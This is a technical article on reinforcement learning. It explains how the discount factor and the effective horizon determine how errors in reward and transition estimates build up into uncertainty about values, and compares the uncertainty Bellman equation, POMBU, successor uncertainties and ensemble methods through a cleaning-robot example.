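# How the Discount Factor and Effective Horizon Set the Size of Value Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning

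## Discounting, effective horizon and uncertainty about value

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards how to act over a sequence of steps. Most of its methods rank actions by an estimate of the total reward that will follow, and most give later rewards less weight. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies this weight at each step. Designers usually choose γ according to how far ahead they want the agent to look for reward, but γ also determines how much of the agent's uncertainty about later steps enters its estimate of long-run reward. With limited data, the estimate can be very uncertain even when the uncertainty about any one step is small.

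### Value and the effective horizon

Take a cleaning robot that works its way down a very long corridor of rooms. The state is the room at which the robot stands. Two actions are open to it there: clean the room and roll on to the next, or stop and call an attendant, which ends the run. Cleaning earns a reward of 1 and stopping earns 0. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and "always clean" is one such rule. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of the rewards from there on:

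V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward at the current step and r₁ is the reward at the next. Researchers also use Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

Under "always clean" every reward is 1, so the value is the sum of the discount weights, S = 1 + γ + γ² + …. Multiplying the sum by γ removes its first term, so γS = S − 1 and S = 1/(1−γ). This sum is the effective horizon, H, the number of undiscounted steps with the same total weight. If no reward exceeds 1, then no value exceeds H.

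| γ | H | Weight of a reward 100 steps away | Steps that hold 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.00003 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.37 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 4,603 |

When γ is near 1, small changes in it cause large changes in the effective horizon H. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the horizon ten times longer.

For values of γ near 1, a little over a third of the total weight lies beyond step H, which is why the last column of the table is so much larger than the second. H is therefore not a cut-off, though some authors use "effective horizon" to mean one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it as the number of steps that contain all but a fraction ε of the discount weight, which for a constant γ is log ε / log γ, rounded up. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses nearly the same definition: the number of steps after which the remaining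 return, scaled by 1−γ, is at most a chosen η. Both numbers grow roughly in proportion to 1/(1−γ), but they also depend on the chosen tolerance. Below, H always means 1/(1−γ).

Nobody can wait for an endless sum to arrive, so most algorithms use the fact that the sum contains a copy of itself. The value of this room equals the reward here plus γ times the value of the next room:

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

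where s′ is the next state. This is the Bellman equation. An algorithm that puts its current estimate of V(s′) into the right-hand side, in place of the rewards that would follow s′, is bootstrapping. The convenience has a price, because any error in the estimate for the next room, multiplied by γ, becomes an error in the estimate for this one. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, give this as the reason that estimating values is harder than ordinary regression: the targets depend on the estimate itself.

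### Epistemic uncertainty, local and propagated

Now suppose a room gives a reward of 0 or 2 on the toss of a fair coin, so that its average reward is still 1. An agent that knows the odds still cannot predict the next reward. This randomness in the environment is often called aleatoric uncertainty, and no amount of data removes it. An agent that has cleaned the room only four times must also estimate the average from four rewards. The standard deviation of that estimate is 1/√4 = 0.5. After a hundred visits it is 0.1, while the standard deviation of a single reward remains 1. The uncertainty in the estimate is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data and shrinks as the agent collects more.

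A state's value is an expected return, so it already averages over the randomness in rewards and transitions. The remaining uncertainty about the value is epistemic, meaning that it comes from limited knowledge of the environment. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) base their analysis on this separation in *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*. They represent the unknown environment with a probability distribution over possible environments, updated with the data. Each possible environment implies its own value for a state, and the variance of those values measures the epistemic uncertainty.

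Local uncertainty is uncertainty about a single step. It can concern the reward (the average reward in this room) or the transition (how often the robot gets stuck on the threshold). *EUBRL* (2025) keeps a separate term for each and then combines them. The separation is useful because an error about where the agent goes next affects every later reward.

When the agent keeps a table of states and actions, *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues, 2018) bounds the local uncertainty by a constant divided by n, the number of times the agent has tried a given action in a given state. The constant contains the square of the largest possible value, which enters through uncertainty about the transitions, so a long horizon can enlarge even the local term.

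Propagated uncertainty, U, is uncertainty about a value, built up from the local uncertainty of all the steps that follow. U is a variance, and its square root is a standard deviation in the same units as reward. Propagated uncertainty can differ greatly from local uncertainty. For example, an agent may have a fair idea of the reward in each room along a corridor but a poor idea of the corridor's value.

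Researchers often measure uncertainty about value by training an ensemble of separate estimators and using their disagreement in place of the distribution. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) describes an ensemble in which each estimator represents the value function under a different hypothesis about the environment's dynamics.

### The uncertainty Bellman equation

Since value obeys a recursion, it is natural to look for one that uncertainty obeys too. O'Donoghue and colleagues derived it and named it the uncertainty Bellman equation. With discounting it reads:

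U(s) = u(s) + γ² E[U(s′)]

The propagated uncertainty at a state is the local uncertainty u(s) of the present step plus γ² times the average propagated uncertainty at the next state. This average is over the actions the policy picks and the next states the agent's average model predicts. Uncertainty about the present reward counts in full toward u(s). Uncertainty about the present transition affects only later rewards, so Luis and colleagues multiply it by γ² in their version of u(s).

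Delaying a value by one step multiplies it, and any error in it, by γ. Variance is the average squared error, so the delay multiplies the variance by γ².

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Dreamer*, arrive at the same factor in a system that starts its imagined experience from invented states. They say that the squared discount sets an "epistemic horizon", beyond which unreliable predictions have little influence. This horizon is shorter than the one for reward. With a discount of 0.99, the reward weights sum to 100, while the weights for the squared discount, 0.9801, sum to about 50.

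As an example of the recursion, suppose an agent has three rooms left in a corridor and γ is 0.9. Each room's estimated reward is 1, with an independent error whose standard deviation is 0.2, so the local variance is 0.04. U is 0.04 at the last room, 0.04 + 0.81 × 0.04 = 0.072 one room earlier, and 0.04 + 0.81 × 0.072 = 0.099 at the first of the three. The agent estimates the first room's value as 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, with a standard deviation of √0.099 ≈ 0.31.

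The averaging depends on the errors being independent. The derivations assume that the agent never returns to a state within an episode, and Luis and colleagues also assume that the agent's uncertainty about one state's transitions is independent of its uncertainty about another's. If the robot circled through one room forever, a single mistake about that room would recur in every term of the sum and nothing would average out. An episode of fixed length T can always meet the first assumption formally if the same room at different times counts as different states, but the errors are still not independent when the agent uses one estimate of the room each time.

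Even under these assumptions, the original equation gives only an upper bound on the variance of the value. When several next states are possible, the errors in their values partly cancel in the average, and a recursion that averages the variances misses this cancellation. Luis and colleagues subtract a correction from the local term and show that the solution is then exactly the variance. In their small worked example, the exact variance at the first state is 15.7, while the best earlier version of the equation gives 21.3, about 36% too high. The exact answer requires the corrected local term at that state to be negative, even though the term is called an uncertainty. The gap disappears when the transitions and policy are both deterministic, as in the corridor.

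With large neural networks the assumptions fail outright, so O'Donoghue and colleagues call their deep-learning algorithm a heuristic. A common way to represent uncertainty in a network is to add a fixed random function to its output, which training cancels wherever there is data. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that under ordinary bootstrapped training this function adds noise to the reward signal, and the noise then spreads through the value estimates. To prevent this, they train separate networks for reward and uncertainty. A deep network therefore only approximates U, which is itself an estimate, and some of the size of the result can come from the training method.

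### Pessimistic value

A cautious agent needs one number that combines what it expects with how unsure it is. The usual choice is the pessimistic value, the estimated value minus a penalty:

pessimistic value = V̂(s) − β√U(s)

To get the pessimistic value, the agent subtracts β standard deviations from the estimate V̂, where β is the penalty coefficient. In the three-room corridor with β = 2, the pessimistic value is 2.71 − 0.63 = 2.08.

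The penalty is mainly used in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns a policy from a fixed dataset without further interaction with the environment. The value of an action that rarely occurs in the dataset may be overestimated by chance. An agent that could try the action would soon discover the error, but an offline agent cannot, so a policy that favors actions with high estimates will also favor the overestimated ones. The penalty lowers the estimates for these rare actions.

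Safety constraints use the same margin. If the expected total of some harm must stay below a limit, a cautious agent requires the estimated total plus β√U to stay below it.

The third use is deferral, which means handing the decision to a mentor, or stopping, when uncertainty is too high. The cleaning robot can defer by calling the attendant, which is worth 0. The robot carries on with β = 2, but with β = 10 the pessimistic value is about −0.4, so it stops. It does so even though it expects a positive reward from every room and has a fairly good idea how large the reward will be.

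Much of the evidence about propagated uncertainty comes from work on exploration, where the agent adds the uncertainty term instead of subtracting it. An action with an uncertain value might be better than it looks, so an exploring agent tries it. O'Donoghue and colleagues developed their equation for exploration, and using it to choose exploratory actions, in place of occasional random moves, improved a standard game-playing agent on 51 of 57 Atari games. Luis and colleagues use nearly the same algorithm for both problems, with a coefficient of +1 for exploration and −1 for offline learning.

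The formula is symmetrical, but errors in U affect exploring and cautious agents differently. An exploring agent that overestimates its uncertainty about an action tries it and collects data that shrink the overestimate, whereas a cautious agent avoids the action, collects no data, and keeps the overestimate. Exploration can therefore tolerate, and even benefit from, a U that is too large. Diaz-Bone and colleagues got a stronger exploration signal by propagating the absolute size of the errors, discounted by γ, than by propagating signed errors, which can cancel. This may well be a good way to find new states, but the resulting signal no longer estimates a variance, so it does not measure how cautious an agent should be given the data.

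Luis and colleagues compared the plain disagreement within an ensemble of value estimates with the same disagreement propagated through the uncertainty Bellman equation, which gives a deliberate overestimate. In exploration, the propagated version beat the alternatives on four of six control tasks. Offline, with the penalty as the only source of pessimism, it averaged 70.4 points over twelve datasets, against 55.8 for plain disagreement. When the agent also took the lower of two value estimates, as a second source of pessimism, the propagated version scored 70.2 and plain disagreement 72.7. Their explanation is that a coefficient of −1 was then probably too strong for the larger uncertainty estimates. A result from exploration can thus support the claim that U identifies the poorly understood actions, but it is much weaker support for any claim about how large the penalty should be.

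The size of the penalty depends on γ as well as on β and the data. If γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99 for a robot in the long corridor, with the same dataset and β, the value of always cleaning goes from 10 to 100. U also rises because more rooms now carry weight in it, even though the robot's knowledge hasn't changed. How does the penalty then change relative to the reward?

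## How errors in reward estimates add up along a trajectory

Whether the penalty keeps pace with the reward as γ rises depends on how the errors at separate steps combine. The simplest case is an environment whose transitions the agent already knows. The robot knows that cleaning a room always takes it on to the next one, but it has only an estimate of each room's average reward, with a standard deviation of σ. Statisticians call σ the posterior standard deviation, because it describes the uncertainty that remains after the agent has taken its data into account. The estimated value can then be wrong only because some of the rewards in the sum are wrong. (With unknown transitions, the range of possible values would multiply the errors as well.)

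### Adding variances and adding standard deviations

If e₀ is the error in the estimated reward here, e₁ the error for the next room and so on, the error in the value is e₀ + γe₁ + γ²e₂ + …. When these errors are independent, their variances add, and each weight enters squared:

U = σ²(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = σ²/(1−γ²)

The standard deviation of the value is therefore σ/√(1−γ²). Because 1−γ² = (1−γ)(1+γ), this equals σ√(H/(1+γ)), or about σ√(H/2) when γ is near 1. The uncertainty Bellman equation gives the same variance, σ²/(1−γ²), if the local uncertainty is σ² in every room.

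Many algorithms simply subtract βσ from every reward, or add it if the agent is exploring, and then compute values as usual. The rest of the algorithm needs no change. But this method discounts and sums the penalties along with the rewards, so it adds standard deviations instead of variances, and the total penalty is β(σ + γσ + γ²σ + …) = βσH.

| γ | H | Variances added | Standard deviations added | Ratio |
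|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.3σ | 10σ | 4.4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 7.1σ | 100σ | 14 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 22.4σ | 1,000σ | 45 |

When γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the value of always cleaning grows tenfold. The penalty also grows tenfold if the agent adds standard deviations, but it only about triples if the agent adds variances.

The standard deviation of a sum is at most the sum of the standard deviations, and the two are equal only when the errors are perfectly positively correlated. The standard deviation of the total error is therefore at most σH. An agent that subtracts βσ at every step is planning for the case in which every room is β standard deviations worse than estimated.

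*Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) explains the excess geometrically. On a plot of the error in one room against the error in another, separate limits on the two errors form a rectangle, while the plausible combinations of two independent errors fill an ellipse inside it. An agent that is optimistic about both rooms at once assumes the pair of errors at a corner of the rectangle, which is an implausible combination. With k rooms of equal weight, using the corner overstates the uncertainty about the total by a factor of √k.

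Osband and Van Roy compared two algorithms in an environment where the agent moves at random to one of many states, each with a fixed reward of 0 or 1. UCRL2, a standard exploration algorithm, sets confidence limits for each state and action separately. In posterior sampling, the agent draws one complete environment from its beliefs and computes values there. After 1,000 episodes, UCRL2's value estimates were badly off when there were many states, even if it knew the transitions exactly, while posterior sampling stayed stable. The errors in this test combine across possible next states and not over time, but Osband and Van Roy saw the same contrast when they lengthened the episode, with rewards and transitions both unknown.

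Rectangles are still used because they are easy to compute with. Even in linear bandits, a simpler class of problems, finding the best action over an ellipse can be NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a fast general method.

### A chain against a single reward

O'Donoghue and colleagues built a small example in which the two ways of adding lead to different choices. An agent has two actions at the start. One leads to a single random reward with standard deviation s, and the episode ends. The other leads into a chain of T states, each with its own random reward. (They call the chain's length H, but this report uses H only for 1/(1−γ).) Each reward in the chain has variance s²/T, so the chain's total reward has the same variance as the single reward. The agent knows where both actions lead, and there is no discounting.

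Suppose the agent has tried each action n times. Its estimate of the single reward has variance s²/n. Its estimate of each reward in the chain has variance s²/(Tn), and T of these add up to s²/n, so the agent is equally unsure about the two actions. The uncertainty Bellman equation gives exactly this answer.

A bonus equal to the standard deviation is s/√n for the single reward. For the chain, the bonuses add up to T × s/√(Tn) = s√(T/n), which is too large by a factor of √T. The agent would have to try the chain T times as often as the single reward before the two bonuses were equal. A smaller β doesn't help, because it shrinks both bonuses in the same proportion.

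They then ran the example with a chain of length 10 and s = 1, averaging over 500 random seeds. The single reward had a mean of 1 and the chain a mean total of 0, so the right choice was the single reward. One agent solved the uncertainty Bellman equation, added random noise to each estimated value in proportion to √U, and took the action with the higher result. The other added a bonus for each step, multiplied by the logarithm of time and a tuned coefficient. The first agent soon settled on the single reward. The second took much longer because the bonus repeatedly led it to try the chain again, and its regret (the reward it lost compared with always choosing correctly) was significantly higher.

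The direction of this result follows from the algebra. The size of the gap is harder to interpret because the agents also differed in how they used uncertainty to choose actions. The example suits the method, since every reward in the chain has an independent error.

O'Donoghue and colleagues conclude that standard deviations, unlike variances, obey no Bellman-style recursion. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general result, which covers any rule that turns an uncertain value into a single score using only its probability distribution. The score can satisfy a Bellman equation in every environment of a broad class with uncertain transitions only if the score of a sum of two independent quantities equals the sum of their scores. The standard deviation fails this test because independent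 errors with standard deviations of 3 and 4 have a combined standard deviation of 5, not 7. The pessimistic value fails for the same reason, so an agent can't carry it exactly from room to room. The agent has to propagate the variance separately and take the square root at the end.

### One room visited for ever

Adding variances can also badly underestimate the uncertainty. If the robot cleans the same room forever, only one average reward is unknown. An estimate that is 0.1 too high makes the value 0.1 × H too high. If the reward estimate has standard deviation σ, the value estimate therefore has standard deviation σH.

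The recursion U = σ² + γ²U still gives a standard deviation of σ/√(1−γ²), as it did in the corridor. At γ = 0.99 that is 7.1σ, but the true value is 100σ, so the recursion's estimate is 14 times too small. At γ = 0.999 it is 45 times too small. The per-step penalty, which was far too large in the corridor, is exactly right in this environment.

The error comes from a term that the recursion leaves out. The variance of a sum of two quantities is the sum of their variances plus twice their covariance, which measures how far they move together. For the reward here, r, and the value of the next state, V′, the full equation is:

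U(s) = σ² + γ²U(s′) + 2γ Cov(r, V′)

In their proof, O'Donoghue and colleagues drop the covariance because they assume the agent never returns to a state, so the next state's value depends only on later states. This assumption fails in the single room. There, V′ is H times the reward whose error is already in the equation, so the covariance is σ²H. At γ = 0.99, the missing term, 2γσ²H, is 198 times the local uncertainty σ². Including it gives the correct result, U = σ²H².

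A method that handles the corridor and the single room with one formula comes from Janz, Hron and colleagues (2018), in *Successor Uncertainties*. For each state they estimate how often the agent will visit every other state in future, with later visits discounted. Call this list of discounted visits ψ. The value is each state's average reward times its entry in ψ, all added together, so if Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the reward estimates, then:

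U = ψᵀΣψ

In the corridor, ψ is 1, γ, γ² and so on, and U is σ²/(1−γ²). In the single room, ψ has one entry, H, and U is σ²H². The formula adds the discount weights of all visits to a room before squaring, whereas the recursion squares each visit's weight before adding.

It also covers the cases in between. The next table gives the standard deviation of the value, in units of σ, for a robot that circles through k rooms with independent errors.

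| γ | H | Never returns | k = 100 | k = 10 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 7.1 | 10.4 | 31.6 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 22.4 | 100 | 316 | 1,000 |

Once the horizon is much longer than the circuit, the standard deviation is close to σH/√k, so it grows in proportion to H even though the errors in the k rooms are independent. With a circuit of 100 rooms, the recursion's estimate is accurate at γ = 0.9 but too small by a factor of more than four at γ = 0.999. The standard deviation grows with the square root of H only while a longer horizon adds new rooms.

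Janz and colleagues designed their method for exploration, and their evidence concerns a slightly different kind of sharing, in which neighboring states have related values because both values include the same later rewards. An agent that draws a random value for each action independently of the others ignores this relationship. In their test environment, the agent must make L correct moves in a row to reach the only reward. They proved that an agent using independent draws makes any particular sequence of L moves with a probability of at most 1 in 2^L, whatever its variances. The uncertainty Bellman equation, used with independent draws, did no better than random exploration, while their method succeeded on large versions of the task. These results show that an agent needs the covariances as well as the variances, but they don't test whether the variances were the right size. Janz and colleagues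 acknowledge that their method can underestimate the uncertainty because it treats the estimated transitions as exact.

### Counting the same room as a new one at each step

The usual way to handle repeated visits to a state is to "unroll" the environment by replacing each state with T copies, one for each step of the episode. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) does this before running its algorithm. In *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) call the assumption that a trajectory never returns to a state "non-restrictive" because the environment can be unrolled. For tasks without an end, they suggest applying the same reasoning with H as the length.

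Whether this works depends on how the agent uses its data. Suppose the robot has spent ten episodes of 100 steps in one room, rewards are not discounted, and a single reward has a standard deviation of 1. If the agent keeps a separate estimate for each of the 100 copies, each estimate averages ten rewards and has a standard deviation of 0.32. The errors are independent because no reward enters two estimates, so their sum over 100 steps has a standard deviation of √100 × 0.32 = 3.2.

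Pooling all 1,000 rewards gives a single estimate with a standard deviation of 0.032. The robot uses this estimate 100 times, repeating the same error each time, so the standard deviation of the total is 100 × 0.032, again 3.2. Adding variances as if the 100 uses had separate errors would give √100 × 0.032 = 0.32, which is ten times too small.

The theory of O'Donoghue and colleagues avoids the mistake by counting visits separately for each time step. The algorithm they ran on Atari games doesn't avoid it, because it keeps one record per action for all time steps and a state can recur. They tuned a coefficient on the uncertainty, which could correct an error of constant size, but the shortfall varies across states depending on how often the agent returns to them.

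Unrolling also conflicts with Luis and colleagues' other assumption, that transitions are independent, because copies of one room have the same transition probabilities. The conflict disappears only if the agent learns about each copy separately. It must then estimate T times as many quantities from the same data, which is a serious drawback when T is large.

Benyamine and colleagues call an unknown quantity "static" if it is drawn once and then stays fixed, and "resampled" if it is drawn again at every step. They define the terms for transitions, but the distinction also applies to rewards. An average reward that the agent doesn't know is normally static, but a recursion that adds variances for repeated visits treats it as resampled.

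In their example, an agent earns 1 per step until it leaves a state, and its chance of staying is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.5, its expected value is 1.39 if that chance is static and 1.33 if it is resampled. Choosing between static and resampled therefore changes even the average value for transitions, whereas for rewards it changes only the uncertainty.

### Errors that different rooms have in common

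An agent can also repeat an error without returning to a room. The robot might judge cleanliness with a badly calibrated sensor, or estimate the reward in every room with a single neural network. Suppose that a fraction ρ of the error variance in each room comes from a cause common to all of them, and that the rest is independent. Then:

U = σ²[(1−ρ)/(1−γ²) + ρH²]

The variance from independent errors grows in proportion to H, and the variance from common errors grows in proportion to H². If only 1% of the variance in each reward estimate is common, the standard deviation of the total is 2.5σ at γ = 0.9, close to its value when all errors are independent. At γ = 0.99 it is 12σ instead of 7.1σ, and at γ = 0.999 it is 102σ instead of 22σ.

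Xu and colleagues call the factor of γ² a necessity, not a parameter to tune. They justify it by the rule that the variance of a discounted sum equals the sum of the variances, each weighted by the squared discount. That rule holds only if the errors are uncorrelated. Their agent simulates every step with the same learned model, so similar states probably have similar errors. The ablations they describe remove the uncertainty term but don't try another discount for it, so the gain in performance supports including the term without showing that γ² is the right discount.

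In principle, an ensemble can give the right spread of values in both environments without a choice between the two sums. Suppose each member has its own estimate of the reward in each room, and these estimates have a spread of σ. If each member bootstraps from its own values, a reward estimate that is 0.1 too high in the single room makes that member's value 0.1 × H too high, so the spread of the values is σH. In the corridor, each member's errors partly cancel, and the spread is about σ√(H/2). But if all members bootstrap from one common target, the average minus the standard deviation, the agent subtracts σ at every step and the penalty is σH in both environments.

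*Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) compares these two designs for offline learning and finds the same difference in order for very wide neural networks. With separate targets, errors accumulate along the trajectory before the agent computes a standard deviation, whereas with a common target the agent computes standard deviations first and then accumulates them. The paper also shows that a network, unlike a table of rooms, may extrapolate from one state to another with a negative weight. Some of the accumulated standard deviations then count with the wrong sign, and the penalty can turn into a bonus. This happened for at least one state in 221 of 1,000 simulations with small random datasets and linear models. With function approximation, therefore, a penalty at every step isn't always the more cautious choice.

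In their experiments, a simulated four-legged robot had to learn a route through a maze from recordings of other journeys. With a common target, the agents failed completely, whether the ensemble had 4 members or 64. With separate targets and 64 members, the agent scored 72.6 on one of the large mazes, against 39.6 for the best earlier method in the comparison. The two versions differed by two lines of code, so this is a cleaner test than the chain experiment. It still doesn't show whether the common target failed because the penalty was too large or because it sometimes had the wrong sign.

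Giving each ensemble member its own target helps only if the members disagree about the source of the shared error. A sensor that reads too high biases every member's estimate in the same way, so the spread between them doesn't reveal the error. Even if shared error makes up only a small fraction ρ of the variance in each reward estimate, it can dominate over a long horizon. Its contribution to the variance of the value estimate overtakes that of the independent errors when the effective horizon H passes about 1/(2ρ), which is about 50 steps for ρ = 1%.

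## How uncertainty about transitions multiplies the effect of the horizon

So far the robot has known where each action leads. Suppose now that it sometimes gets stuck on the threshold between two rooms, which ends the run, and that it has to estimate how often this happens. If it underestimates the probability of getting stuck by 0.01, its value estimate can rise by much more than it would from a reward estimate that is 0.01 too high, which adds only 0.01 to the value at that step, whatever γ is. The error in the probability can have a larger effect because it raises the estimated chance of collecting every later reward.

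### What an error about the next state is worth

If the robot overestimates its chance of reaching the next room by δ, it underestimates its chance of getting stuck by the same δ. The resulting error in the value of the present room, from this step alone, is:

γδ × [V(next room) − V(stuck)]

An error in the transition probability affects the value estimate only through the difference between the two values. If every possible next state had the same value, the agent could be quite wrong about where it was going and still get the value right. But values can lie anywhere between 0 and H, so the difference can be as large as H. If the next room is worth 50 and being stuck is worth 0, an error of 0.01 in the probability changes the estimate by about 0.5, which is half the reward for cleaning a room.

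After n tries of an action, the error in its estimated transition probabilities is of order 1/√n. To turn this error into uncertainty about the value, an algorithm multiplies it by a value difference and adds up the results over the steps. This uncertainty grows as H², H^1.5 or H, depending on which value difference the algorithm uses and how it combines the steps.

### Using the largest possible value

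The simplest choice is to assume the largest possible difference at every step. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of an average of n samples to roughly their range divided by √n. Next-state values can differ by up to H, so the error per step is of order H/√n. *Exploration Bonus for Regret Minimization* (Qian, Fruit et al., 2018) describes an established exploration method that adds a bonus of this size to every reward. Over an effective horizon of H steps, these bonuses add up to order H²/√n, as would a cautious agent's penalties.

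Adding variances removes half a power of H. In the version of the uncertainty Bellman equation by O'Donoghue and colleagues, the local uncertainty is at most

(σ_r² + k × Q_max²)/n

where σ_r² is the variance of a single reward, k is the number of states that the action can lead to, and Q_max is the largest possible value. With rewards of at most 1, Q_max is H. At γ = 0.99 its square is 10,000, so uncertainty about the reward hardly matters next to uncertainty about the transition. Leaving out k and the reward term, the recursion adds up to H²/n × 1/(1−γ²), or about H³/(2n). The standard deviation is therefore of order H^1.5/√n.

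Using Q_max lets the agent compute the local uncertainty from visit counts alone, without information about which next states are good. But it also makes the agent treat a step between two nearly equivalent rooms as if all its future reward depended on which room it reaches.

### Using the estimated values of the next states

Zhou, Li and Wang (2019), in *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Estimated Uncertainty and Conservative Policy Optimization*, replace the largest possible value with the agent's own estimates. Their algorithm, POMBU, uses this local uncertainty, written here with a discount factor:

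u(s, a) = Var[R + γ Σ P(s′) V̄(s′)]

The variance is over the environments the agent considers possible. R and P are the unknown average reward and transition probabilities, and V̄ is the average value across those environments. If the next states have similar values, uncertainty about P adds almost nothing to the variance.

For a table of states, the size of this bound has a simple form. Suppose the rewards are known, the policy is deterministic, and the agent's beliefs about each set of transition probabilities follow a Dirichlet distribution. This is a standard distribution over unknown probabilities, described by one count for each possible outcome. If the counts add up to n and the average probabilities are p̄, then each P(s′) has variance p̄(s′)[1−p̄(s′)]/(n+1), and any two of them have covariance −p̄(s′)p̄(s″)/(n+1). Putting these into the formula gives:

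u = γ² Var_p̄[V̄(s′)]/(n+1)

Here the variance is over the next state, drawn from the average model. It measures how much the next state's value would vary if the average model were right.

The same quantity appears in an older recursion, which concerns randomness in the environment and not limited data. Let W(s) be the variance of the discounted return from a state when the agent knows the environment. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, use the fact that W obeys its own Bellman equation:

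W(s) = γ² Var[V(s′)] + γ² E[W(s′)]

In the average model, this is POMBU's recursion with a local term n+1 times as large. If n is the same for every state and action, the solutions differ by the same factor, so

U = W/(n+1)

POMBU's bound thus equals the variance of the return under the average model divided by n+1, where n is the total count. An agent that averaged the returns of n+1 complete, independent runs would have the same uncertainty.

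With rewards between 0 and 1, a return lies between 0 and H, so its standard deviation is at most H/2. The standard deviation from POMBU's recursion is therefore at most H/(2√(n+1)), which is of order H/√n. The largest-value factor gives H^1.5 because using it amounts to assuming that the agent's expected return can change by order H at every step. The changes can't all be that large, because their variances add up to the variance of the return, which is at most H²/4.

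Zhou and colleagues make the argument less formally. Their local uncertainty depends on the estimated values and not on Q_max, so they say it depends less on the horizon. They prove that it is never larger than O'Donoghue and colleagues' version, and they illustrate the difference with a chain of T states and two equally credible models. In the first model, every action ends the run with no reward. In the second, one of the two actions earns 1 and moves the agent along the chain, while the other ends the run. The policy picks between the actions at random. In their comparison, both methods overestimate the uncertainty, but theirs is much closer to the truth, especially for long chains.

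The average value of a state never exceeds 1/3, however long the chain, because the run is likely to end at every step. For the advancing action at the start of a long chain, the true standard deviation is 0.71 and POMBU's is 0.77. The older method takes T as the largest possible value and gives about 1.15T, or 115 for a chain of 100 states. This environment is close to the worst case for the older method because its values stay so far below their theoretical maximum.

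The example also assumes that the agent's uncertainty about one state is independent of its uncertainty about another. If one of the two models were right everywhere, the value of the advancing action would be either 0 or 2. Its standard deviation would be 1, which is more than POMBU's supposed upper bound.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether their uncertainty estimates were the right size, which few papers in this area do. In two simple tasks where a point moves through space for 30 steps, they divided the actual errors in the estimated values by the estimated standard deviations. After enough training, the ratios roughly followed a standard normal distribution, as they should if the estimates are accurate. Thirty steps is short, so the test doesn't show how the estimates would behave at an effective horizon of 100 or 1,000 steps.

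### Subtracting a further term

POMBU's bound still leaves out the partial cancellation of errors between possible next states. Luis and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average variance, across those states, of the error in their values.

In a corridor where each threshold has its own unknown crossing probability, estimated at 99% from 100 observations of each, POMBU's standard deviation at γ = 0.99 is about 2.9 and the exact standard deviation is about 2.5. If the crossing probability rises with γ so that the expected length of a run grows with H, both standard deviations grow in proportion to H, and the correction changes only the constant. The correction can matter more when the environment branches widely. With k equally likely next states and independent errors, the uncorrected recursion passes back the average of the k variances, which is k times the variance of the average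 next-state value.

Luis and colleagues tested the correction in two grid worlds where the agent keeps a table of states. In DeepSea, the agent descends one row of an L × L grid at each step and must always move right, with a small penalty each time, to reach the only large reward. It never returns to a state, as the theory assumes. Over 1,000 episodes, Luis and colleagues' exact version learned the task in fewer episodes and had lower regret than POMBU's bound. The exact theory requires allowing negative local uncertainties, and they got the best results by allowing values down to −0.05.

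The other environment has seven connected rooms and episodes of 40 steps, and the agent can return to the same square. The exact version again had the lowest regret. Luis and colleagues also tried a more direct method, which samples several complete environments from the agent's beliefs, solves each one and takes the variance of the resulting values. This method explored considerably worse, which they attribute to its larger variance estimates taking more episodes to shrink.

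This comparison gives evidence about magnitude that the regret figures alone don't. The direct method doesn't assume that transitions are independent or that the agent never returns to a state. Apart from sampling error, its estimate is the variance that the agent's beliefs imply. If the recursions give much smaller numbers in an environment with cycles, it is probably because they leave out errors that recur. The recursions still led to better exploration, so here too, success in exploration is weak evidence about how large a penalty should be.

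With neural networks, POMBU's local term can become too small to use. Luis and colleagues found that its average size was often around 0.001, even where the value estimates in their ensemble disagreed widely. The term measures how much the average value function varies across the predicted next states, so it nearly vanishes if that function is flat or if the models predict similar next states. They therefore propagated the ensemble's disagreement instead, which overestimates the uncertainty because the disagreement already includes uncertainty from later steps.

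### A room with a 1% chance of getting stuck

Suppose that the robot cleans a single room over and over. Each step earns 1, and afterwards the robot continues with probability p or gets stuck for good. It has made 100 attempts and got stuck once, so its estimate of p is 0.99. With γ = 0.99, the estimated value is:

V = 1/(1−γp) = 1/0.0199 ≈ 50

The standard deviation of the estimate of p is √(0.99 × 0.01/100) ≈ 0.00995. A small change in p changes the value by about γV² ≈ 2,500 times as much, so the standard deviation of the value is about 25, or half the value.

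This calculation treats the value as a straight-line function of p, which isn't quite right for an error this large. With a Dirichlet distribution and counts of 99 and 1, the value has a standard deviation of about 22 and an average of about 60, not 50. The estimate also varies widely if the number of times the robot got stuck changes by one. It would be 34 if the robot had got stuck twice in its 100 attempts, and 100 if it had never got stuck.

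POMBU's recursion gives a much smaller number. The next state is worth either 50 or 0, so the variance of its value is 0.99 × 0.01 × 50², or about 25. Multiplying by γ² and dividing by the 100 visits gives a local uncertainty of 0.245. The recursion is then:

U = 0.245 + γ²pU

This gives U ≈ 8.2 and a standard deviation of about 2.9, which is too small by a factor of nearly nine.

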